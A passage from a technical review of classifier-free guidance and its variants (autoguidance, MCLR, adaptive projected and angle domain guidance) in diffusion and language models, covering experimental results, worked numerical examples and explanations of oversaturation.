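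|---|---|---|---|
| A dragon | 25% | 49.4% | 91.5% |
| A dog | 25% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Yesterday | 50% | 50% | 7.3% |

The token-level sampler doesn't favour "A", because the prompt doesn't affect the first word. It favours "dragon" only after "A" has been chosen. The text-level tilt does favour "A", because "A" can lead to the most distinctive opening. To reproduce the text-level tilt one token at a time, a sampler would have to weight each next token by the sum of the tilted values of all its continuations, which is far too much to compute for long texts.

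The logarithm of the denominator $Z_i$ is γ − 1 times a Rényi divergence between the next-token distributions with and without the prompt. It is zero where the prompt makes no difference and positive elsewhere. Compared with the text-level tilt, token-level guidance therefore penalizes texts that pass through many positions where the prompt changes the next-token distribution. Jiang and Ma's formula for guided DDIM contains a similar penalty.

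Contrastive decoding avoids this mismatch because it never rescales probabilities, and the differences for individual tokens add up exactly to the difference for the whole text. Its search is weak because it keeps only five partial texts, which cover very few of the possible ones.

### System prompts in instruction-tuned models

More recent work tests whether guidance still helps models already trained to follow instructions. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used it to make models follow their system prompts, which models often disregard when a user's message conflicts with them. The reference run omitted the system prompt. A cut-off borrowed from contrastive decoding, with α = 0.1, excluded implausible tokens and brought modest gains.

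They applied guidance both to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chatbot model from Meta, and to a version that they had trained further on examples of obeying system prompts and on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the percentage of tests passed:

| Test | Meta's model | With guidance | Further trained | Further trained, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written requests | 47.3 | 57.7 | 66.9 | 68.2 |
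| Distracting conversations | 61.9 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 83.9 |
| Precise constraints | 66.2 | 77.2 | 83.8 | 85.1 |

The 17-point gain on distracting conversations is well outside the margin of error. After the extra training, guidance adds one to three points, and the error ranges overlap. The results also use the best guidance setting for each benchmark, so they look somewhat better than they would with settings chosen in advance.

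Mu and colleagues suggest that guidance amplifies the model's existing mechanisms for obeying system prompts. This would explain why guidance helps less after training has strengthened those mechanisms. They also point out that preference training, like guidance, uses a negative example, the worse answer in each pair. Where developers have the resources for it, preference training gives a larger improvement than guidance and doesn't require a second run of the model for every token.

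### Masked diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models, a newer type, start with a row of blank positions rather than writing from left to right. The model predicts the tokens for all the blanks at once, fills in a few, and repeats until none are left. At each step, guidance combines the predictions with and without the prompt, as before.

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, examined how its effect varies from prompt to prompt. They gave LLaDA-8B 200 prompts for each of 13 tasks, such as including certain keywords or avoiding commas, and generated 24 texts per prompt at each of nine weights from γ = 1 to γ = 5. The success rates for five of the tasks were:

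| Task | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid commas | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Include five keywords | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Meet a length requirement | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Repeat a keyword as requested | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Express a given sentiment | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

These averages combine prompts that respond differently to guidance. Zhou and colleagues classify 62% of prompts as needing guidance, 23% as succeeding without it and 9% as harmed by it. The rest either failed nearly every time or fitted no category. The shares were almost the same for a second model, Dream-7B.

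This classification is rough, however. A prompt counts as needing guidance if its success rate at any of the eight higher weights beats the unguided rate by more than 10 percentage points. With 24 texts per weight, a prompt whose true success rate was 50% at every weight would usually pass this test by chance, so the 62% is probably too high. A prompt counts as harmed if its success rate drops by more than 10 points at γ = 5, without a comparable gain at some lower weight. The 9% therefore measures harm at a strong setting, and some of those prompts may be unaffected at γ = 1.5.

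Zhou and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when another language model, here GPT-2, can predict a text well. On all seven tasks they checked, perplexity was lowest at γ = 1.5, and at γ = 5 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times that. For texts with a given sentiment, it was 84 without guidance, 31 at γ = 1.5 and 132 at γ = 5. The steep rise at high weights indicates increasingly odd text. The initial fall is harder to interpret, because repetitive text is also predictable. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the method that produced the most repetitive text had by far the lowest perplexity.

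A calculation for a single step explains how guidance can help one prompt and harm another. Let δ be the difference between a candidate's log-probabilities with and without the prompt, and q the chance that the finished text will succeed if the sampler takes that candidate and then continues without guidance. For γ close to 1, Zhou and colleagues show that one guided step changes the chance of success by approximately

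$$(\gamma-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\delta, q).$$

Suppose two candidates are equally likely. The first has δ = 1 and succeeds 80% of the time, and the second has δ = 0 and succeeds 40% of the time. The covariance between δ and success is 0.1, so a step at γ = 1.5 raises the chance of success by about 5 percentage points. If the success rates are swapped, the same step lowers it by about 5 points. Guidance favours tokens that the prompt makes more likely, which are not always the ones that satisfy the request.

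Most of the benefit of guidance comes early. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues looked for the earliest point at which they could turn guidance off without reducing success. Stopping there kept the success rate within 3 points of full guidance on all 13 tasks, and on the sentiment task it raised success from 67% to 71%. In the three kinds of task for which they report it, more than half of the text was typically still blank when guidance stopped. The 13-task result includes prompts for which they found no safe stopping point and kept guidance on. When they counted only the prompts for which guidance was turned off early, they could not rule out a loss of more than 3 points on five of the 12 tasks that had such prompts.

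## Correcting the model's errors or overshooting the data

Guidance moves samples away from the distribution that the model learned, but not necessarily away from the data, because the learned distribution has errors. If that distribution is too broad, for example, narrowing it can bring the samples closer to the data.

Suppose the data are Gaussian with variance 1, a trained model has learned a variance of 1.25, and a worse model, used as the reference, has learned 5/3. The precisions (inverse variances) of the two models are 0.8 and 0.6, so the tilted distribution has a precision of 0.8γ + 0.6(1 − γ). At γ = 2 the precision is 1, and the tilted distribution equals the data distribution, although neither model has learned it. At γ = 3 the precision is 1.2, and the tilted distribution is narrower than the data distribution.

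Guided DDIM narrows the distribution faster as γ increases. Its variance here is 1.25 × 0.75^(γ−1), which falls to the data's variance of 1 at about γ = 1.8 and to 0.70 at γ = 3. Raising γ above 1 moves the samples steadily away from the learned distribution. It also moves them closer to the data until γ reaches about 1.8, then further away.

### Autoguidance

Log-loss gives a reason to expect learned distributions to be too broad. It pushes a model to cover everything in the data, including rare regions with too few examples for it to learn what good images look like. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that broken images come from these regions. Karras and colleagues expect diffusion models to behave similarly, because the denoising error they minimize is closely related to log-loss.

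"Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself" argues that ordinary classifier-free guidance pushes samples both towards the label and away from the unconditional model's errors. The unconditional prediction lacks the label, but it is also less accurate, because predicting without a label is harder and gets only a small share of the training. For EDM2-S, a small ImageNet model, FID (lower is better) is 2.56 with labels and 11.67 without them.

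Autoguidance keeps only the second push. Its reference model is a smaller or less trained version of the main model, and both receive the same label. The formula is unchanged, but the implied reward is now the log-ratio of the two models' densities, which measures how much more likely a sample is under the better model. Contrastive decoding applies the same contrast to text.

The method relies on both models making similar errors in the same places, with larger errors in the weaker one. The step from the weaker model's prediction to the stronger one's should then point towards the truth, and going further in that direction should remove some of the remaining error. Guidance does little where the two models agree. If the weaker model's error is exactly k times the stronger one's, the guided error is γ + (1 − γ)k times the stronger one's, which is zero at γ = k/(k − 1). For k = 2, the best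 weight is therefore 2, and at γ = 3 the error is as large as it was without guidance, but in the opposite direction.

Karras and colleagues illustrated this with two classes of points in a plane. Each class is a thin branching tree made of 1,016 narrow Gaussians. They trained a small network for 4,096 iterations and, as the weaker model, one with half as many units per layer for 512 iterations. The results were:

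- **No guidance.** Many samples fell in the empty space between branches.
- **Classifier-free guidance at γ = 4.** The stray samples disappeared, but so did whole branches of the class.
- **Scores lengthened by 40%.** Samples gathered in the dense parts of the tree and left the outer branches empty.
- **Autoguidance at γ = 3.** Samples stayed close to the branches without systematically losing any.

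The networks in this example output a log-density, so one can plot the ratio of the two densities directly. The worse model's density is more spread out, so in the plot for classifier-free guidance the ratio falls with distance from the tree and its gradient points inwards. Karras and colleagues say that this guidance "overshoots" and makes the distribution narrower than the true one, though they think this does not seem to harm images in practice.

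On ImageNet, they measured the following FIDs:

| Model | No guidance | Classifier-free guidance | The same, at some noise levels only | Autoguidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, 512 × 512 pixels | 2.56 | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| EDM2-XXL, 512 × 512 pixels | 1.91 | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
| EDM2-S, 64 × 64 pixels | 1.58 | 1.48 | not reported | 1.01 |
| EDM2-S without labels, 512 × 512 pixels | 11.67 | not applicable | not applicable | 3.86 |

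The last row is the strongest evidence for the correction account. Guidance cannot raise p(c|x) in a model without labels, so the improvement must come from the difference in quality between the two models.

For EDM2-S at the larger image size, the best guide was one model size smaller and was trained for a sixteenth as long, which added 3.6% to the training compute. Most of the benefit came from the shorter training. A full-size guide with less training gave an FID of 1.51, while a smaller guide with full training gave 2.13.

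FID compares the samples with real images, so these improvements mean the samples moved closer to the data, at least in the features that FID uses. The scores are somewhat optimistic because Karras and colleagues chose the settings by FID, in a search with about 30,000 evaluations, and report the best of three runs. They didn't measure precision and recall, so their claim that autoguidance preserves variety rests on FID and example images. *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025), which applied autoguidance to the shapes of molecules, found that it raised precision but might lower recall.

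 Autoguidance can also go too far. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), its images became oversaturated at weights above about 2.

### When the two models' flaws differ

Karras and colleagues tested the assumption of shared errors by damaging a good model that had an FID of 2.56. They first switched off a random 5% of the network's units in the main model, which raised its FID to 4.98, and 10% in the guide, which raised its FID to 15.00. Guiding the main model with the guide at γ = 2.25 brought FID back to 2.55. In a second test, they raised the noise in the input by 10% for the main model and 20% for the guide, which raised their FIDs to 3.96 and 9.73. Guidance at γ = 2 brought FID back to 2.56. Both weights are close to 2, the value the formula above gives when the guide's error is twice as large as the main model's.

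Guidance did not help at any weight when one model was damaged in the first way and the other in the second, because their errors were unrelated. For example, if the two errors are perpendicular and the guide's is twice as long, the squared length of the guided error is γ² + 4(γ − 1)² times that of the main model's error. This factor is eight at γ = 2. The best weight is 0.8, which takes a weighted average of the two predictions instead of exaggerating their difference.

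Guides that differ from the main model in other ways also work poorly. Karras and colleagues got no benefit from a guide trained on less data, or from guiding a model stored at low numerical precision with an even less precise copy. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) used the version of a model from before reinforcement learning to guide the version from after it. The results were mixed and generally worse than classifier-free guidance at selected noise levels. In *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026), which applies diffusion-like models to text, only checkpoints from early in training worked as guides. Every checkpoint saved after the entropy of the generated text had risen failed, so a less-trained model is not necessarily a useful guide.

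### Weakly separated classes

A learned class can also be too broad because it contains traces of other classes. In *MCLR*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in SiT-XL/2, an ImageNet model, by computing FID between images of different classes. A higher value here means that the classes are further apart. For all 28 pairs of eight selected classes, the generated classes were closer together than the real ones. The gap was large for park benches and bubbles (239 for generated images, 347 for real ones) and small for Egyptian cats and broccoli (312 and 315).

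The average over all pairs was 298.1 for real images, 249.8 for unguided samples and 310.5 at γ = 2. Guidance closed the gap of 48.3 between unguided samples and real images, then overshot the real value by 12.4. The guided classes are therefore too far apart on average, but this figure doesn't measure whether they have the right shape.

MCLR (maximum inter-class likelihood ratio) is a way to increase the separation by training. Let q(x|c) be the model's distribution, x a real image of class c, and y a real image from a randomly chosen class. The objective to maximize is

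$$\mathbb{E}[\log q(x|c)] + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\log q(x|c)] - \mathbb{E}[\log q(y|c)]\big).$$

The first term is ordinary log-likelihood. The second, with strength η, raises the probability of images from the class relative to images in general. Since y follows p(x), the whole objective is the integral of h(x|c) log q(x|c), where

$$h(x|c) = p(x|c) + \eta\,\big(p(x|c) - p(x)\big).$$

Where h is positive everywhere, this is the log-likelihood for data distributed as h, so the best q is h itself. Where h is negative, the objective pushes q towards zero, and the rest is rescaled to sum to one. (The proof sets a small minimum for q, because log q would otherwise go to minus infinity and the objective to plus infinity.)

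MCLR extrapolates densities, whereas guidance extrapolates their logarithms. In the earlier example of beach pictures, η = 2 corresponds to γ = 3. The MCLR optimum would be 48% people outdoors, 36% open water and 17% sandcastles, while the tilted distribution has 7%, 10% and 83%. Even as η grows without limit, the share of sandcastles under MCLR approaches only 26%, because a difference between densities can't grow as fast as a power of their ratio.

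### A model with leakage

Li, Jia and colleagues describe the weak separation with a simple error model, in which the learned distribution for a class is a mixture of the right distribution and the distribution of all images:

$$q_0(x|c) = (1-\rho)\,p(x|c) + \rho\,p(x).$$

When MCLR fine-tunes such a model, q₀ replaces the first p(x|c) in h, while the difference p(x|c) − p(x) comes from the training images. With η = ρ, the correction cancels the leakage and recovers p(x|c) exactly.

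With ρ = 0.2 in the beach example, 6.8% of the model's "beach" pictures are of kinds that never have that caption. The table compares MCLR with the tilted distribution computed from the same faulty model and the exact p(x):

| | People | Water | Sandcastle | Not a beach | KL(data‖model), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned model | 0.580 | 0.270 | 0.082 | 0.068 | 0.072 |
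| MCLR, η = 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| MCLR, η = 1 | 0.535 | 0.330 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.010 |
| Tilted, γ = 1.3 | 0.539 | 0.286 | 0.137 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| Tilted, γ = 2 | 0.365 | 0.263 | 0.364 | 0.007 | 0.208 |

The larger correction, η = 1, overshoots, although it remains closer to the data than the learned model. Tilting with γ = 1.3 also helps, removing almost half of the stray pictures and reducing the divergence from the data by about a third. At γ = 2, tilting removes nearly all of them but more than triples the share of sandcastles, leaving the distribution much further from the data than without guidance. Tilting can't recover the data distribution at any weight, because it multiplies probabilities and the model's error is additive.

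In a simulation with four Gaussian classes in a plane and ρ = 0.75, Li, Jia and colleagues found that both MCLR and guidance reduced the number of samples in the wrong class. Both methods distorted the classes at large strengths, and MCLR at η = ρ came closest to the true distribution.

Leakage alone can't explain the gains on ImageNet. The usual distances from real images pool the samples of all classes, and leakage does not change the pooled distribution. If every class contains the same fraction ρ of all images, the average over classes is (1 − ρ)p(x) + ρp(x), which equals p(x). Yet for EDM2-L, a larger model, MCLR reduced one such distance, FD-DINOv2, from 67.7 to 42.5, and classifier-free guidance reduced it to 39.9. (FD-DINOv2 is computed like FID but with a newer image network.) The model must therefore have had other errors that both methods reduced. Recall also fell, from 0.61 to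 0.49 with MCLR and to 0.51 with guidance, and removing leakage would not cause that either.

### Guidance as the solution to a training problem

Li, Jia and colleagues also prove that the guided score minimizes a weighted version of the MCLR objective. Diffusion models can't easily compute log-likelihoods, so this version uses denoising errors instead. It also multiplies the penalty for each noisy image from a random class by the ratio of its conditional to its unconditional density. At any given noisy image, the problem then reduces to choosing the vector s that minimizes

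$$(1+\eta)\,\|s-s_c\|^2 - \eta\,\|s-s_u\|^2,$$

where $s_c$ and $s_u$ are the conditional and unconditional scores. Expanding the squares gives ‖s‖² − 2s·[(1 + η)s_c − ηs_u] plus a constant, so the minimum is at (1 + η)s_c − ηs_u. This is the guided score with γ = 1 + η. Replacing the two scores with those of a stronger and a weaker model gives autoguidance.

The theorem holds even when both scores are exact and nothing needs correcting, so it doesn't establish whether guidance corrects errors or overshoots the data. It also treats each noise level separately, so it doesn't show that the distribution of finished samples optimizes any objective. Li, Jia and colleagues note that the version with denoising errors is not equivalent to the likelihood objective in general.

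Without the extra weighting, the best score still uses guidance wherever the noisy counterpart of h is positive, but the guidance strength varies from image to image. If r is the ratio of conditional to unconditional density, then γ − 1 becomes 1/((1 + 1/η)r − 1). At η = 1, this is 0.71 for r = 1.2 and 0.05 for r = 10. Guidance therefore weakens where the label is already clear, whereas the usual weight stays constant.

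### Tests of the correction account

Guidance does more than correct errors. The examples with exact scores show that it also changes the samples of a model that has no errors. For the two Gaussians with a shared centre, guided DDIM at γ = 3 reduced a correct variance of 1 to 0.25. With exact scores, guidance can only move samples away from p(x|c). In a real network, it can both correct errors and overshoot the data, and the balance depends on the size of the errors and the guidance weight.

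The benefit should then shrink as models improve, but the ImageNet results only partly support this. Classifier-free guidance reduced FID by 13% for EDM2-S and by 5% for the much larger EDM2-XXL, and autoguidance reduced it by 48% and 35%, respectively. Measured by FD-DINOv2, however, the reductions were almost the same for both models, at 24% and 23% for classifier-free guidance and 47% and 44% for autoguidance. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

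A higher classifier probability does not show whether guidance is correcting the model's errors or overshooting the data. *Provable Efficiency of Guidance in Diffusion Models for General Data Distribution* (2025) proves that guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c|x), even though some individual samples may get worse. The average would fall both when guidance corrects a class whose samples stray into other classes and when it exaggerates a class the model had already learned correctly. A measure with a known value for real data, such as the distance between classes, is more informative because it can show when guidance has gone past that value.

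Another test is whether guidance improves the individual predictions. Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, added noise to real data and looked for the weight γ at which the guided prediction of the clean data had the smallest squared error. For most of the models and guidance methods they tested, that weight was 1 or less. The squared error is a parabola in γ, so in those cases every weight above 1 gives worse predictions than a weight of 1. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, the published weight of 4.5 raised the error at every step, by up to four times.

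This is strong evidence against the simplest form of the correction account, in which the weaker prediction has the same error, only larger. It is less conclusive about whether guidance can bring stray samples back. Backour and colleagues measured the error on noisy versions of real data, but a sampler that has already made mistakes reaches noisy images unlike any in training.

Their results at different noise levels support part of Karras and colleagues' explanation, because guidance helped where differences in the quality of the two predictions mattered most. In a small ImageNet model, the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions at high noise was almost entirely information about the label, and guidance there made FID worse. At lower noise, the difference was smaller than the model's error, and guidance improved FID by 4% to 10%.

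Guidance can also make existing errors more harmful. Luo, Yao and Li (2026), in *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models*, study errors that have no effect on the distribution until guidance changes it, so testing the model without guidance would not reveal them. For example, an error that pushes samples anticlockwise around zero rotates a round cloud centred there but leaves its distribution the same. If guidance shifts the cloud to the right, the same error pushes it upwards. Luo and colleagues show that, for some Gaussian mixtures, such errors can account for most of the divergence between guided samples from learned scores and those from exact scores when the guidance weight is large.

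Backour and colleagues propose a different explanation for the benefit of guidance. Because a denoiser predicts averages over possible clean images, its predictions vary less than the images do, and guidance adds variation back. When they chose the guidance weight so that the variance of the predictions matched that of the data, they got 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose published weight is 7.5. The same method came close to the published weights of ten other models.

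They also found one pair of models for which guidance worked in both directions. Pushing Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from CommonCanvas, another text-to-image model, improved FID and FD-DINOv2 compared with either model alone, and so did the reverse. Shared errors of different sizes cannot explain this. If the shared error is 1 in one model and 2 in the other, pushing the worse model away from the better one at γ = 2 increases its error to 3.

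The variance account has limits too. With exact predictions and infinitely many steps, unguided DDIM already reproduces the data, so the missing variation matters only because real samplers take few steps and use imperfect networks. Developers also choose published guidance weights partly by how the pictures look, so predicting those weights does not show that they bring the samples closest to the data.

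## Oversaturation and samples outside the data

People can often see when guidance pushes an image model's samples past the data. Ho and Salimans noted that their ImageNet samples at γ = 4 had saturated colours, and users often run text-to-image models at higher weights than that. *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models* (Sadat, Hilliges and Weber, 2024) shows that high guidance can also produce excessive contrast, simplified compositions, scenes that don't fit together and misspelled signs.

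Guidance may oversaturate images because it favours pictures whose captions are easy to infer and these tend to be garish. But extrapolation also makes values larger, which alone can push colours to their limits.

### How the excess builds up

Image models commonly represent pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1. An exact prediction is an average of clean images, so it stays on that scale, but an extrapolated prediction may not. If the conditional prediction for a pixel is 0.9 and the unconditional one is 0.6, guidance at γ = 3 gives 1.5, which is brighter than a pixel can be. Such values can't come from the tilted distribution, because it excludes every image that p(x|c) excludes.

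The excess can accumulate because each step starts from the result of the last one. Suppose the noise halves at every step, so that DDIM moves the noisy image halfway towards the predicted clean one. A patch of sky has an average brightness of 0.3. The conditional prediction leaves the patch as it is, and the unconditional prediction is always 0.02 darker. At γ = 10, the guided prediction is 0.18 brighter than the current patch, so each step adds 0.09, and after ten steps the brightness is 1.2. At γ = 1 it would still be 0.3. (This assumes that the network accepts each brighter patch as normal. A real network might correct some of the excess.)

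Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, observed the problem in Imagen, Google's text-to-image model. High guidance weights pushed the pixel values in its predictions outside the range from −1 to 1. The network had trained only on noisy versions of images within that range, so its input at the next step was unlike its training data. The images looked unnatural, and sampling sometimes diverged.

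Small differences with the same sign at every step add up, while differences that change sign largely cancel. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, looked for this pattern in Stable Diffusion. Removing fine detail from both predictions left the images oversaturated, which suggests that the excess comes from broad areas of colour. Setting the smooth part of the predictions to zero wherever it had changed little since the previous step reduced the oversaturation. Doing the same where it had changed a lot did not help and sometimes ruined the image. These results support the explanation only loosely, because the evidence consists of example images and setting a region to zero removes wanted colour along with the excess.

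### Clipping the predicted image

The simplest fix is to clip every predicted pixel to the range from −1 to 1 at each step. Saharia and colleagues call this static thresholding. They found it essential at large weights, where it prevented blank images, but the images still became oversaturated and lost detail as the weight rose.

Their own method, dynamic thresholding, works as follows:

1. Take the absolute values of all pixels in the predicted clean image and find a chosen percentile, s.
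2. If s is above 1, clip the prediction to the range from −s to s.
3. Divide everything by s.

Suppose a prediction contains pixels at 0.6, 1.2, 1.5 and 2, and s is 1.5. Static thresholding turns them into 0.6, 1, 1 and 1, so three different shades become one. Dynamic thresholding gives 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1, which keeps more of the differences and leaves only two pixels at the limit.

Saharia and colleagues compared the methods over a range of guidance weights and report that dynamic thresholding made images more realistic and closer to their captions, especially at very large weights. But they obtained Imagen's best FID on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, with γ = 1.35 in the network that generates the initial small image, and used γ = 8 only in the networks that enlarge it.

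Dynamic thresholding requires a known range of values. Many newer models, including Stable Diffusion, run diffusion on latents, which are compressed versions of images that a decoder turns into pixels. Latents have no fixed limits, so the method cannot be applied to them directly. Sadat and colleagues add that images made with dynamic thresholding tend to lack detail.

### Adaptive projected guidance

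Sadat and colleagues change the guidance term before it enters the prediction. Let D be the conditional prediction of the clean image and Δ the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions, so that ordinary guidance gives D + (γ − 1)Δ. Any such difference splits into a part parallel to D and a part orthogonal (at right angles) to it. When the parallel part points the same way as D, adding it only multiplies the image by a number above one:

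$$D + (\gamma-1)\Delta_{\parallel} = \left[1 + (\gamma-1)\frac{\|\Delta_{\parallel}\|}{\|D\|}\right] D.$$

A two-pixel image shows the effect. If the conditional prediction is (0.8, 0.4) and the unconditional one is (0.7, 0.4), their difference is (0.1, 0). The part of the difference parallel to the conditional prediction is (0.08, 0.04), a tenth of that prediction, and the orthogonal part is (0.02, −0.04). At γ = 5, ordinary guidance gives (1.2, 0.4), which puts the first pixel out of range. Adding only the parallel part gives (1.12, 0.56), which is the conditional prediction scaled by 1.4. Adding only the orthogonal part gives (0.88, 0.24), which changes the relation between the pixels but hardly changes the length of the vector.

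Adaptive projected guidance (APG) combines this split with two other changes. At each step, the sampler does the following:

1. **Difference.** Convert both network outputs into predictions of the clean image and subtract the unconditional one from the conditional one.
2. **Reverse momentum.** Add β times the running total from the previous step, where β is negative, typically between −0.25 and −0.75. The result is the new running total.
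3. **Rescaling.** If the result is longer than a chosen radius r, shrink it to length r.
4. **Projection.** Split it into parallel and orthogonal parts and multiply the parallel part by η, which is zero by default.
5. **Update.** Add γ − 1 times what remains to the conditional prediction.

Reverse momentum weakens whatever stays the same from step to step. With β = −0.75, a constant difference, such as the steady push towards brightness in the sky example, settles at 1/1.75, or 57%, of its original size. If β is below −1, the running total grows instead of settling. At β = −1.5, Sadat and colleagues measured an FID of 13.38, compared with 6.49 at −0.75.

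The conversion in the first step matters. Projecting onto the predicted noise instead of the predicted image produced pictures that barely differed from those of ordinary guidance, because being parallel to the noise has little to do with making the image itself stronger.

They measured saturation as the average of the saturation channel after converting each picture to hue, saturation and value, and contrast as the standard deviation of its grey levels. Each cell below gives ordinary guidance first and APG second:

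| Model | γ | Saturation | Contrast | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 4 | 0.46 → 0.33 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 10.42 → 6.49 |
| EDM2-XXL | 2 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.23 → 0.21 | 8.65 → 4.94 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 4 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 19.14 → 9.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 10 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 27.53 → 22.21 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 15 | 0.28 → 0.18 | 0.24 → 0.17 | 26.29 → 25.35 |

The first three are ImageNet models. Precision stayed within 0.03 of its value under ordinary guidance in all five, and recall rose, so APG also restored some of the variety that guidance removes. APG added about 0.45 milliseconds per step for Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 130 milliseconds for one run of the network.

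Lower saturation is not always better, since a black-and-white picture has none, so it is more useful to compare generated images with real photographs. For 100 images from each source, the colour values under APG were closer to those of real ImageNet pictures and less concentrated at the extremes.

Sadat and colleagues credit the projection with most of the reduction in saturation, but their ablation on EDM2-S supports this less clearly. Reverse momentum and rescaling without the projection achieved 0.09 of the total reduction of 0.13, leaving saturation at 0.37. Without rescaling it was 0.34, and without momentum 0.33. The effects of the three changes evidently overlap, and they did not report saturation for the projection alone. Rescaling also caps the guidance term, so some of the improvement may come from weaker guidance at the same nominal weight.

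Their simulation with exact scores has a similar problem. It uses two Gaussian classes in 500 dimensions, centred at −2 and +2 in every coordinate. APG removes the drift that ordinary guidance causes. But the line between the centres passes through zero and each class is narrow, so the guidance term is almost exactly parallel to the conditional prediction. Projection therefore removes nearly all of the guidance, and the simulation can't show that the useful part survives.

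Song and Lai found much smaller gains from APG when they compared it with their own method, which halves the smooth part of the guidance term in slowly changing regions. For Stable Diffusion XL at γ = 15, APG reduced saturation from 0.39 to 0.36, and their method reduced it to 0.37. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 at γ = 10, APG reduced it from 0.35 to 0.33, and their method reduced it to 0.30. Their FIDs for Stable Diffusion XL are also about four times those of Sadat and colleagues, so the two set-ups must differ. Each team was testing its own method against a rival, and the size of APG's effect on these models remains uncertain.

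### Longer latents and angle domain guidance

Latents can be too long, much as pixel values can be too large. In *Angle Domain Guidance*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2025) generated pictures for 100 COCO captions with Stable Diffusion 3.5. The average length of the finished latents rose with the guidance weight, and longer latents decoded into more saturated pictures. Developers train the encoder so that latents roughly follow a standard Gaussian. In high dimensions, nearly all samples from that distribution have about the same length, so a much longer latent lies outside the data.

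They also prove a result they call norm amplification. It applies to a mixture of Gaussian classes with the same round shape, when the target class's centre lies further out in some direction than every other centre. If guided and unguided DDIM start from the same noise, the guided sample ends up further out in that direction. Chidambaram and colleagues analysed this overshoot for two classes. It extends to many because the pushes away from the other classes all have an outward component.

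The theorem gives the direction in which guidance moves samples, but does not show that their norms grow. If two classes are centred at 10 and 12 on a line, guidance towards the class at 10 moves samples towards zero and reduces their norms. Moving outward usually increases the norm when the data surround zero, as latents roughly do, but the evidence that norms grow is the measurement on Stable Diffusion.

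A second theorem shows that, just outside the centre of such a class, the guided score points against the class's own score and so leads towards points less probable under p(x|c). The region where this happens grows as γ increases.

Jin and colleagues' fix, angle domain guidance (ADG), turns the prediction instead of extending it. At each step, ADG measures the angle between the conditional and unconditional predictions, multiplies it by γ − 1, and caps the result at 60°. It then turns the conditional prediction away from the unconditional one by that angle. This is not an exact rotation, but they prove that the new prediction is at most √2 times as long as the conditional one.

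In typical cases the change in length is smaller. Suppose the two predictions are equally long and 5° apart, and γ = 7. Ordinary guidance makes the prediction 15% longer, while ADG turns it by 30° and makes it 4% longer. Keeping only the orthogonal part, as in APG's projection, still makes it 13% longer, because adding a vector at right angles also adds length. This supports Jin and colleagues' objection that APG slows the growth in length without stopping it. APG's rescaling does limit the guidance term, but only to (γ − 1)r, which rises with γ.

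The comparison of the methods used 10,000 COCO captions and Stable Diffusion 3.5 with only ten sampling steps. The table gives two scores, and higher is better for both. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its caption, and the ImageReward score comes from a network trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

| γ | CLIP: ordinary | CLIP: APG | CLIP: ADG | ImageReward: ordinary | ImageReward: APG | ImageReward: ADG |
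|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.316 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.317 | 0.319 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.317 | 0.319 | 0.321 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.304 | 0.318 | 0.322 | −0.14 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.290 | 0.316 | 0.324 | −0.66 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The repairs make little difference at low weights. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to compare pictures made with ADG and with ordinary guidance. At γ = 2, it rated 9,726 of 10,000 pairs as similar. At γ = 10, it rated the ADG picture better in 8,001 pairs and the ordinary one better in 81.

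### What the repairs show

Pictures can match their prompts more closely without the garish colours. In the table, the match under ordinary guidance deteriorates beyond γ = 4, while ADG at γ = 15 matches captions better than ordinary guidance did at any weight tested. Much of the damage at high weights therefore comes from the arithmetic of extrapolation, not from the goal of making the caption easy to infer.

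Sadat and colleagues' evidence on this point is weaker. When they replaced ordinary guidance with APG, the share of ImageNet samples that a classifier recognized went from 0.97 to 0.96, and the CLIP measure stayed at 0.31. But accuracy that close to its ceiling might hardly change even if guidance became much weaker, and in Jin and colleagues' data, CLIP scores barely differ between γ = 2 and γ = 4.

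Some of the saturation may still come from the tilted distribution itself. If vivid photographs of beaches are captioned "beach" more often than dull ones, the tilted distribution contains a larger share of vivid photographs, all with valid pixel values. Separating the two causes would require measuring the saturation of samples from the exact tilted distribution, which none of these experiments did.

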